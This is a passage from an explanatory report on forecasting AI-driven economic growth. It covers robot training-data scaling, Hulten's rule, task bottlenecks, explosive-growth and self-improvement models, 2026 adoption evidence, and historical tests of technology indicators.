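In one of the broadest recent tests, *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) trained versions of a robot model on four amounts of data, from 300 to 30,000 hours, and tried them on tasks from 20 groups of skills. One robot did better with 30,000 hours than with 300 in 19 of the 20 groups, and a second robot did better in 18. The second robot had less than two hours of its own recordings for six of the groups, but it went from no successes to at least some in five of them.

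None of the 240 attempts at zipping succeeded, across both robots and all four amounts of data, so a hundredfold increase in data made no difference to that skill. The developers did not hold training compute constant, so some of the improvement on other skills may have come from longer training.

A narrower test shows how gains from data can run out. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation* used recorded demonstrations to teach a robot to fold clothes. The robot succeeded 34% of the time with 30 hours of demonstrations and 84% with 120 hours. Another 40 hours brought no improvement, with a success rate of 82%. The paper attributes the remaining failures to situations that the robot gets into through its own mistakes, which an expert's demonstrations never include. It argues that people have to step in during the robot's attempts and record the corrections.

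The two results are compatible, because a wider range of data can keep adding skills after one skill has stopped improving. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates were still rising as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings from real robots. Forecasters who extend a curve therefore need to know whether the extra hours contain new tasks or more examples of the same one.

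Robot recordings are slow to collect, so developers also train on first-person video of people using their hands. In *EgoScale* (2026), each doubling of the hours of video reduced the error in predicting human movements by about the same amount, and real robots completed more of their tasks. This trend fits the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), but the fit is weak evidence for what happens with amounts of data outside the tested range. The trend can't continue forever, since the error would eventually fall below zero.

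*UniWAM* (2026) compared training on between 250 and 5,000 hours of robot data with and without the same amount of human video. The human video made the robot worse in the smaller experiments and started to help at about 1,000 hours. Aghajanyan and colleagues found a similar change from competition to benefit for speech and text. A forecaster relying on a small experiment could therefore dismiss a kind of data that works well at a larger scale.

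An hour of data from one robot may also be of little use for training another. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) found that errors fell steadily with more data once the movements of different robots were in a common format. Otherwise, a model has to use part of its capacity to reconcile the formats. Total hours of robot data are therefore not a good indicator on their own.

Precise tasks require even more training data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that failure rates on three tasks, including inserting a peg, fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, for example, cutting it from 10% to 1% would take 100 times as many. The data needed for a given success rate also rose ever more steeply as tolerances tightened. A robot that moves boxes well may therefore need much more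 data before it can assemble electronics.

Success rates also leave out speed, cost and supervision. If a clothes-folding robot succeeds 84% of the time, a person has to notice and deal with the failures, about one item in six. Most published results come from a robot's own developers, who choose the tasks. Independent testers could track progress better by repeating the same tasks every year in rooms new to the robots, and recording the time taken and every human intervention.

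### If office work changes first

AI may transform office work while robots still struggle with manual tasks such as fastening zips. Programmers, lawyers and accountants work largely with text, code and numbers, and AI has far more text than robot data to learn from. Epoch AI expects the digital parts of scientific research to advance more than the physical parts by 2030. A forecaster who waited for robots to improve could miss the start of the transformation.

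Office workers also read charts, scanned forms and screens, and they talk in meetings, so AI needs more than text to replace them fully. But late fusion can supply much of this ability, and nearly every frontier model already accepts images. Developers have therefore mostly met the multimodal requirement for office work, and further growth in multimodal training is a weak signal of what happens next.

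How much this objection matters depends on which event the forecaster is predicting. Poor robots are only weak evidence against the automation of most office jobs, for which the price and reliability of completed office tasks are better indicators. Progress on physical tasks matters much more for a forecast of 20% or 30% annual growth, because an economy can hardly double every three or four years unless building, manufacturing and transport speed up as well. Even then, robots could start late and improve quickly if AI that works with text and code speeds up robotics research, so a few years of slow progress would be limited evidence against such growth.

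## Tracing the steps from better AI to faster growth

All three signals come from the start of a long chain. Suppose an insurer wants to settle claims faster. A developer first has to train a model that can read forms, letters and photographs at an affordable price. A software company builds the model into a product, the insurer buys it, and managers rearrange the work so that staff stop retyping what the program has already read. The same staff can settle more claims a day only after all these steps. If many firms make similar gains, national productivity rises. Growth could stay high for longer if AI also helped people invent things.

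| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| From cheaper or broader AI to a useful product | The model passes tests but makes too many mistakes on real work |
| From product to adoption | Checking the output costs more than the product saves, or the law requires a person |
| From adoption to reorganised work | Staff finish one task sooner, and the file then waits on the next desk |
| From reorganised work to productivity | The faster task was a small part of total cost |
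| From productivity to faster invention | Experiments and clinical trials take as long as before |

### Small savings

For small changes, economists estimate the effect on the whole economy with Hulten's theorem, named after Charles Hulten. In its simplest form,

productivity gain = share of all costs affected × proportional cost saving

If customer service makes up 5% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 30% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%. The saving frees 1.5% of the economy's workers and equipment for other uses. If firms take ten years to adopt the technology, it adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to productivity growth over that decade.

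The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used a version of this rule to argue that AI's effects will be modest. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) combines existing estimates of how many tasks AI affects with estimates of the saving on each. In his 2024 draft, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The rule gives that result if, for example, AI cuts the cost of 4.7% of all work by 15%. He then lowered the estimate to under 0.55%, because some tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success for a model to learn from.

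Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's method but questioned some of his empirical choices. With different inputs, they calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also described a gain of about that size as plausible. Another objection is that the method counts savings only on tasks that people already do, so it misses new products and any speeding up of research.

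Even by Aghion and Bunel's estimate, growth would rise only from 2% a year to 2.7%. An economic transformation needs either much larger savings, for which the simple rule no longer works, or a lasting increase in the rate of invention.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a company has 100 equally paid workers, 20 of whom do paperwork, and every unit it sells needs the same mixture of paperwork and other work. If AI does the paperwork at no cost and the 20 clerks join the other 80 workers, output rises by a factor of 100/80 = 1.25. AI that is even better at paperwork can't raise output further, because the paperwork is already free. If the clerks can't do the other jobs, output doesn't rise.

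In practice, firms can partly replace one kind of task with another. Economists measure how easily they can do so by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when tasks have to be in fixed proportions and rises as they become easier to swap. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs:

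output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Their formula leaves the output of all other tasks unchanged. If every freed worker and machine could move to those tasks, the result would be larger by a further factor of 1 / (1 − s). When 20% of costs vanish, the two assumptions give these increases in output:

| σ | Other tasks unchanged | Freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|
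| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 0.75 | 1.95 | 2.44 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The last row is a mathematical limit, but it shows how much depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that σ can't exceed the elasticity between capital and labour, which one review of the literature puts at 0.3 on average and other recent papers at 0.4 to 0.7. They also note that computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of American business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a larger share on it as it got cheaper.

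If machines became infinitely productive in a third of the economy, roughly all cognitive labour, GDP would rise by only 19% with σ at 0.3, rise by 50% with σ at 0.5, and more than triple with σ at 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a similar calculation by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP also rises by 19%. For that case, the formula above gives 19% with σ at 0.2 and 35% with σ at 0.3.

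The assumption about freed workers matters as much. If everyone AI replaced could move to the remaining tasks, the 19% gain from automating a third of the economy would become about 78%. Few accountants can become electricians or nurses within a year or two, so 19% is probably the better estimate for the first years but too low for later decades.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If automation continues at its historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030. If firms can also eventually automate every task, income becomes infinite around 2060.

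These results depend on an unusual source, ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to estimate what share of tasks each industry had automated at different dates. From those estimates they conclude that, across private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti also warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

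Critics mostly dispute how long the bottlenecks will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to this question. In a personal blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in their fastest case. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls a large acceleration "distinctly possible" but argues that the large gains must wait until machines can do the vast majority of the limiting tasks.

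### The case for explosive growth

Davidson's 2021 report and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments, both begin with a limit on today's economy. A richer country can build more factories and computers, but not more workers. If AI and robots could eventually do nearly everything workers do, the bottlenecks would disappear, because the country could expand everything it needs by spending money.

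A simplified economy in which machines do all the work shows why growth could then speed up:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If an economy reinvests 24% of its output, each dollar of machines produces a third of a dollar a year, and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 0.24 × 1/3 − 0.05 = 3% a year. If better technology doubles the output per dollar of machines, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. In today's economy, the same improvement would raise growth only temporarily, because there would be too few workers to run the extra machines.

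Growth keeps accelerating if AI also does research. A larger economy can then run more AI researchers, and their inventions raise the output of each machine, making the economy larger again. Davidson sees a similar loop in the long acceleration of world growth. More food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. The loop weakened when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it by turning extra output directly into extra workers.

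Epoch AI thinks the chance of explosive growth, meaning growth above 30% a year, at some point this century is about even, perhaps slightly better. It finds several common objections weak. For example, energy use could grow a thousandfold before reaching physical limits, and cities could cover about a hundred times as much land. It takes two other objections more seriously: regulation, and the chance that full automation will take a century or more. Explosive growth also might not happen if AI were so hard to control that people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks themselves, and the other tasks depended heavily on that quarter.

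Bottlenecks limit how far output rises, while the speed of automation determines how fast it gets there. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and never do the other 5%. With σ at 0.3, their formula gives a 3.6-fold increase in output. That adds about 3.3% a year if spread over forty years, or about 14% a year if spread over ten, after which growth falls back. A forecaster who expects permanent bottlenecks should still give some probability to a short period of very fast growth.

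Neither growth model predicts when AI will be able to do most tasks. Epoch AI argues that the largest plausible gap in computation between AI that begins to affect the economy and AI that can fully automate it is about ten orders of magnitude. It thinks better hardware and software could close that gap in under forty years. The timing also depends on robots, whose costs Epoch AI's review describes as unclear.

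### When AI improves AI

Research on AI could speed up before the rest of the economy does. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency keeps rising while outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power, stay fixed.

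Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In the basic model, the acceleration is self-sustaining if

a + b × c > 1

where

- a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones,
- b is the effect of AI capability on the discovery of new algorithms, and
- c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

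If the total is 1.2, doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes the yearly improvement 2.3 times as large, so the growth rate rises by 15%. If the total is 0.8, the yearly improvement is only 1.7 times as large, and the growth rate falls by 13%. In older industries such as farming and chip-making, *a* alone is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. With *a* that low, growth would speed up only if AI's help with research raised the total above 1.

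To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both triple each year, so this factor is 1. The second is the effect of capability on research effort, which nobody has measured well. The third is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, and put this factor at 6.5. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

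The current figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that they work four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it appears to be getting stronger.

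They also think the engineers' figure is probably too high, and people's labour is only one part of research, so the true value may be below 9%. But the threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, which is below the 9% figure. That combination may be unrealistic, because research effort has probably grown faster recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months. The finding is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for reassuring us that the loop is weak.

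A self-sustaining loop in AI research would not guarantee faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI could accelerate in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to judge. Revenue can also create a loop, because better models bring in money that pays for the computing and data needed to improve them further. This already happens at individual companies, although investors still provide much of the money. Local opposition can interrupt this loop, as when developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

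### Evidence from firms in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same US Census Bureau question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*, published the figures in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in a little under five years. But this measure counts a café the same as a bank, and it doesn't measure how much of a firm's work AI does.

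Large companies have gone further, with little change in reported profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This is weak evidence against a productivity gain, because competition can force firms to pass their savings to customers. But if large savings had spread quickly, at least the first adopters should have kept some of them for a while.

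In programming, the gains from AI shrink between the task and the finished product. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. MIT Sloan described the study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* A release also needs testing, review and a decision about what to build, and more releases add little to output if few people want the extra software. Treating the rise in coding activity as a rise in productivity would therefore greatly overstate the effect.

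Cunningham and colleagues cite a broader survey, in which Ivan Yotzov and co-authors questioned more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost 0.5% a year, which is closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's. Executives may misjudge both past and future effects, but they have few obvious reasons to hide a large gain.

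### The productivity J-curve

AI could still raise productivity later even if it brings no gains today. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a general-purpose technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Firms first have to redesign jobs, train staff and organise their data. This work is an investment, but official statistics miss much of it.

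Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. When AI arrives, ten of them spend a year redesigning how the company works, and the other 90 make 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the company has built something of lasting value. If the new design later allows all 100 to make 120 units, measured productivity rises sharply, and its path over time looks like the letter J. Part of that rise is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment, so the figures first understate the gain and then overstate it.

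The theory fits the long delays that followed electricity and computers, but people can also use it to excuse a technology that never delivers. A forecaster would expect flat productivity both early in a J-curve and if AI had little effect, so flat productivity alone hardly distinguishes the two. Evidence of the hidden investment, such as time spent on retraining and redesign, would help. If the theory is right, the firms that reorganised first should also start to outperform similar firms after a few years. If they don't, forecasters should be less willing to explain weak results as a delay.

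### Where the three signals stop

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability measures the first step in the chain, the falling cost of making AI. The part of that fall due to better software is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is a term in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. But the condition also depends on how much research speeds up as AI improves, which training costs don't measure. The number of AI papers is at best a rough guide to human effort, one input to that research.

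Multimodal training is an attempt to widen the range of tasks machines can do. That matters for the bottleneck argument because Jones and Tonetti attribute most past productivity growth to using machines for more tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost.

None of the three signals measures adoption, reorganisation, output or how easily one task can replace another. They also don't provide either of the two numbers in Hulten's rule, which are the share of the economy's costs that AI has affected and how much firms have saved. If training costs fell tenfold next year, a forecaster would still have to find out both.

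## Testing the signals on earlier technologies

Some earlier technologies became much cheaper or attracted far more research, and economists know how growth developed afterwards. A forecaster can therefore check how often such a signal came before a rise in growth. The check is fair only if the forecaster decides what counts as a signal before looking at the growth data. Anyone who already knows that American productivity growth rose in 1995 can find some computing statistic that changed direction a few years earlier.

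### Scoring an indicator

Before looking at the data, the forecaster has to choose a series, the threshold at which it counts as a signal, the event to predict, and the longest acceptable wait between signal and event. A signal followed by the event in time is a hit, a signal that isn't is a false alarm, and an event without a signal is a miss. The forecaster counts all three, along with the periods that had neither a signal nor an event, which are also correct results.

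Economists who study financial crises have developed this method furthest. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a warning system in which a signal counts as correct if a currency crisis follows within 24 months. They compare indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = share of calm months with a signal ÷ share of pre-crisis months with a signal

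Suppose a country has 300 months of data and two crises, so that 48 months fall in the two years before a crisis.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 12 | 18 |
| No signal | 36 | 234 |
| Total | 48 | 252 |

The indicator signals in 25% of the pre-crisis months and 7.1% of the calm ones. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a ratio of 0.29, and the inverse, 3.5, is the likelihood ratio of a signal. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless. Because there are so many more calm months than pre-crisis ones, 18 of the 30 signals are still false alarms.

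Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, applied the method to 28 countries and 91 crises. The ratios ranged from 0.26 to 2.7. The best indicator by this ratio was the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices) compared with its trend, but it ranked only 15th by the share of crises it signalled at least once. It signalled for long periods before some crises and not at all before others. A forecaster should therefore report the share of events missed as well as the ratio.

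Edison, like Kaminsky and colleagues, set each threshold at the value that gave the lowest ratio on past data, which makes the indicators look better than they are. The 1997 Asian crisis was a harder test, because it came after the data used to set the thresholds. The system showed weaknesses in the Asian economies months beforehand, but overall it often missed crises or predicted ones that never came.

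### Electricity and computing

No earlier technology raised growth to 20% a year, so a historical test has to use a smaller event. A rise in productivity growth of at least one percentage point, lasting several years, is about the largest event available in the historical record. Electricity and computing both meet this threshold, at least in the sectors and periods that economists have studied.

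Light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to History News Network. The economic historian Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery and took about two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in American manufacturing then sped up by five percentage points in 1919–1929, according to a summary of David's work in Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

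Much of the delay came from the layout of the factories. A steam engine drove every machine through belts, so owners had stacked the floors around it. Small motors let them arrange machines in the order of the work, but they had to rebuild or replace the factory first. David found that installing these motors correlated with the later acceleration in productivity, which supports the J-curve explanation of such delays.

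A forecaster who took the first power stations as a signal that growth would speed up within twenty years would have recorded a false alarm in 1901. A forecaster who waited until electric motors supplied half of factory power would have had almost no warning, because growth was already starting to speed up.

Computing followed a similar pattern. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a computation fell from 1940 onwards, 55 years before productivity growth rose. The economist Dale Jorgenson told a meeting reported by the National Academies that the quality-adjusted price of computers fell by about 15% a year until 1995 and then about twice as fast. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) put the fall at nearly 28% a year between 1995 and 1998. Firms responded by buying far more computers. Hardware's contribution to growth increased more than fivefold, to 0.46 percentage points a year, and software and communications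 equipment added another 0.30. American labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5% in the second half of the 1990s.

The long fall in prices therefore preceded the boom by decades, but the faster fall in 1995 did not precede it. The price of computing also did not predict when the boom would end. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, find that productivity growth returned to just above 1.5% a year in 2004–2012. Information technology contributed 0.64 percentage points of that, slightly less than in 1974–1995, although they judge that chips were still improving rapidly.

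Official price indexes, by contrast, showed chip prices falling much more slowly after the mid-2000s. Byrne and colleagues think these indexes understated the decline. A growth forecast would therefore have depended on which index the forecaster used, and the index that tracked the technology better would have produced the worse forecast.

### Cheaper products and more papers without faster growth

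*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collects cost records for dozens of technologies. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of 57% a year over 13 years of data, compared with 39% for transistors and 10% for solar panels. Sequencing has not transformed the economy as computing has, so a faster fall in cost does not necessarily mean a larger effect on growth.

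The cost of DNA sequencing began to fall much faster than the cost of computing around 2008, when laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. No comparable rise in productivity growth followed. Hulten's rule may explain this. If sequencing made up 0.1% of an economy's costs, making it free would raise productivity once, by about 0.1%. Larger gains would have to come from new medicines and crops, which still need years of trials. Sequencing may still produce those gains, but its price is little help in predicting when they will arrive.

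Solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Although the price fell steeply, solar power was too expensive for ordinary electricity supply for most of that time, so it had little effect on other industries. A better threshold would have been the date when solar power, including installation, became cheaper than the alternative in a given place. Even then, solar mainly makes electricity cheaper or cleaner for existing uses, without automating the work of the people who use it.

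Solar also shows that a test can easily produce a false success. Panel prices have fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. With a twenty-year limit, the rise in American productivity growth in 1995 would count as a success, although solar panels had nothing to do with it. A test based on growth statistics therefore needs evidence that the technology caused the growth.

The count of nanotechnology papers is the closest parallel to the count of AI papers. *Identification and visualization of the intellectual structure and the main research lines* cites a study by Braun and co-authors, which found that the number of papers with "nano" in the title grew exponentially from the early 1990s. According to *Last Fifteen Years of Nanotechnology Application with Our Contribute*, the US government's nanotechnology programme grew from about $270 million in 2000 to $1.9 billion in 2010 and then stayed roughly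 level. That review still describes nanotechnology as the cause of "a new industrial revolution".

The sales figures are much less impressive. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) reports that nanowires, nano solar cells and nanoprint lithography each had a market below $100 million in about 2015. A broad definition of nanotechnology would give a far larger total, because modern computer chips have parts only nanometres across. But chipmakers were already shrinking those parts before nanotechnology became a fashionable research field, so it would be hard to attribute most of those sales to the boom in papers.

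| Technology | Signal | Threshold date | Later economic effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Generating stations in New York and London | 1881 | Manufacturing productivity growth five points faster in 1919–1929 | 38 years |
| Electricity | Motors supply half of factory power | about 1920 | The same | None |
| Computing | Cost of a computation starts to fall | about 1940 | US labour productivity growth about one point faster from 1995 | 55 years |
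| Computing | Computer prices start to fall twice as fast | 1995 | The same | None |
| DNA sequencing | Cost starts to fall much faster than computing's | about 2008 | No rise in growth traced to it | No event |
| Solar panels | Price falls by about 10% a year | 1980 | No rise in growth traced to it | No event |
| Nanotechnology | Papers grow exponentially | early 1990s | Small markets for several named products | No event |

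### A larger set of forecasts

Funk's study has a larger sample, but it checks whether each technology reached a large market, which is much easier to achieve than faster economic growth. In 2001 and each year from 2003 to 2005, the magazine *Technology Review* named ten technologies it expected to have a profound effect on the economy. Funk looked up their sales, mostly for 2015. Only four of the 40 had passed $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Seven were too vague to check. The magazine also missed at least eight technologies that passed $10 billion, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablets.

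That makes 4 hits, 29 false alarms and 8 misses. Calculating a noise-to-signal ratio also requires the number of technologies that the magazine left out and that stayed small, and nobody has a list of those. If there were 30, the ratio would be 1.5, which is worse than random guessing. If there were 300, it would be 0.26, as good as the best indicator in Edison's study. Any similar score for AI signals would depend just as heavily on how many such technologies the analyst included.

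Funk blames the poor results on the magazine's reliance on university researchers, who favoured subjects that were active in scientific journals. The technologies that succeeded mostly depended on rapid improvements in chips and the internet. This is some evidence that cost trends are a better signal than paper counts. However, Funk looked for the missed technologies among known successes and explained the pattern afterwards, so the idea still needs a test on new forecasts.

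Whether a forecast counts as correct also depends on when it is checked. *Technology Review* named natural language processing in 2001. After 14 years, Funk found a market of $1–5 billion, which made the forecast look like a false alarm. After 25 years it was clearly correct, since today's language models belong to that field and OpenAI alone sold about $10 billion of services in the third quarter of 2026.

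### Extrapolating a cost trend

Forecasts of whether a cost will keep falling have a much better record than forecasts of whether growth will follow. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

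The two best-known formulas are the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The two usually agree because production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially, so the doublings came at regular intervals. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

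The laws give different predictions when production stops growing. If AI training follows Wright's law, a long freeze in developers' budgets would slow the fall in the cost of training a model to a fixed capability. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that many gains depend on the size of training runs also suggests this. But forecasting costs with Wright's law requires a forecast of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test, avoids this difficulty by assuming that the forecaster already knows future production.

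Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong a forecast based on Moore's law is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version,

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which has a variance of K²/m. A forecast τ years ahead repeats that error τ times, which multiplies its variance by τ².

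With seven yearly changes (m = 7) and a five-year forecast, the bracket is 5 + 25/7 = 8.6. Its square root is 2.9, so the typical error is 2.9 times K, the noise in a single year. Forecasters usually have to estimate K from the same data too, which multiplies the mean squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 1.5 here, so the typical error rises to 3.6 times K.

| Technology | K | Typical error after five years, with m = 7 |
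|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.15 | 1.7-fold |
| Transistors | 0.24 | 2.4-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | 20-fold |

Technologies that improved faster also tended to have noisier costs, so the steepest trends are the hardest to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version predicts, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to be followed by similar years. Once they allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well for forecasts up to twenty years ahead. They also found some evidence that, in forecasts more than eleven years ahead, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted.

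The method gives a rough forecast for GPT-2, whose training cost fell 590-fold in seven years. The first and last prices are enough to estimate the trend, which implies a further 95-fold fall over the next five years. They aren't enough to estimate K, but Farmer and Lafond's relationship between speed and noise suggests a value of about 0.71. With the correction for runs of good and bad years, the typical error is then about 15-fold. The five-year fall could easily be anywhere from 6-fold to 1,400-fold, with about a 5% chance of no fall at all. This range may be too narrow, because GPT-2's cost has fallen slightly faster than that of any technology in the sample.

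### Broken trends in AI's own past

Extrapolation has worked very well at least once in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a computer would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But winning at chess had no noticeable effect on economic growth, so even a perfect forecast of the technology would not have helped predict the economy.

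Expert systems came closer to a real economic signal. These programs, popular in the 1980s, applied if-then rules collected from specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check and complete customers' computer orders, and by 1986 the program was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. According to Russell and Norvig, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

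Expert systems had sales and documented savings, which are better evidence than papers or training costs, yet the boom soon collapsed. Their rules were expensive to collect and maintain, and the programs failed on cases the rules did not cover. American productivity growth stayed near 1.5% a year until 1995, and the rise that followed came from other kinds of computing. A forecaster who had allowed ten or fifteen years for expert systems to take effect might have wrongly credited them with that rise.

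The best-known broken trend is more recent. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. The largest run in its data was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. At that pace, the largest run in May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that month, used about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute at the frontier grew four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months.

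A simple budget calculation would have shown that the earlier trend could not continue for long. If computing operations per dollar improve 1.3-fold a year, 11.5-fold annual growth in compute requires spending to grow almost ninefold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $10 million to $550 billion in five years. Spending can grow that fast for a while from a small base, as it did between 2012 and 2017, but no company could have sustained it.

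AI kept advancing despite the slowdown, and GPT-3 was a large improvement on earlier language models. Anyone who used the 3.4-month doubling as a sign of a coming transformation would have expected far too much compute by 2020, but it would also have been a mistake to treat the end of that doubling as evidence against a transformation.

### How much two successes can prove

Electricity and computing are the only clear hits in the table. Even a perfect score on two events proves little, because an indicator that preceded only 22% of such events would still precede both about one time in twenty. The two cases also aren't fully independent, since computers run on electricity.

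Economists also chose the cases with hindsight. They call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies partly because growth followed. The cost data have a similar bias. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Removing them was reasonable for studying improving technologies, but nobody in the 1950s could have known that the sample would include solar power but not nuclear power.

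The most important difference is that none of these technologies automated research. Computers sped up scientists' calculations, and cheap sequencing gave biologists far more data, but people still had to choose the questions, design the experiments and interpret the results. If AI takes over most of that work, growth could follow sooner and be much faster than the table suggests, though past technologies can't be used to estimate how much sooner or faster. The historical false alarms should carry less weight if studies show that AI makes research much more productive, but a steeper fall in training costs alone would not be a reason to disregard them.

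## Checking the signals against measures closer to the economy

Training costs could keep falling steeply whether or not economic growth is about to speed up. Forecasters can learn more by also tracking measures closer to the economy, such as what customers pay for AI, how much research AI does on its own, and how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. Most of these measures should hardly change if the early signals are a false alarm, but they give less warning because they change later.

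### The Transformation Tracker

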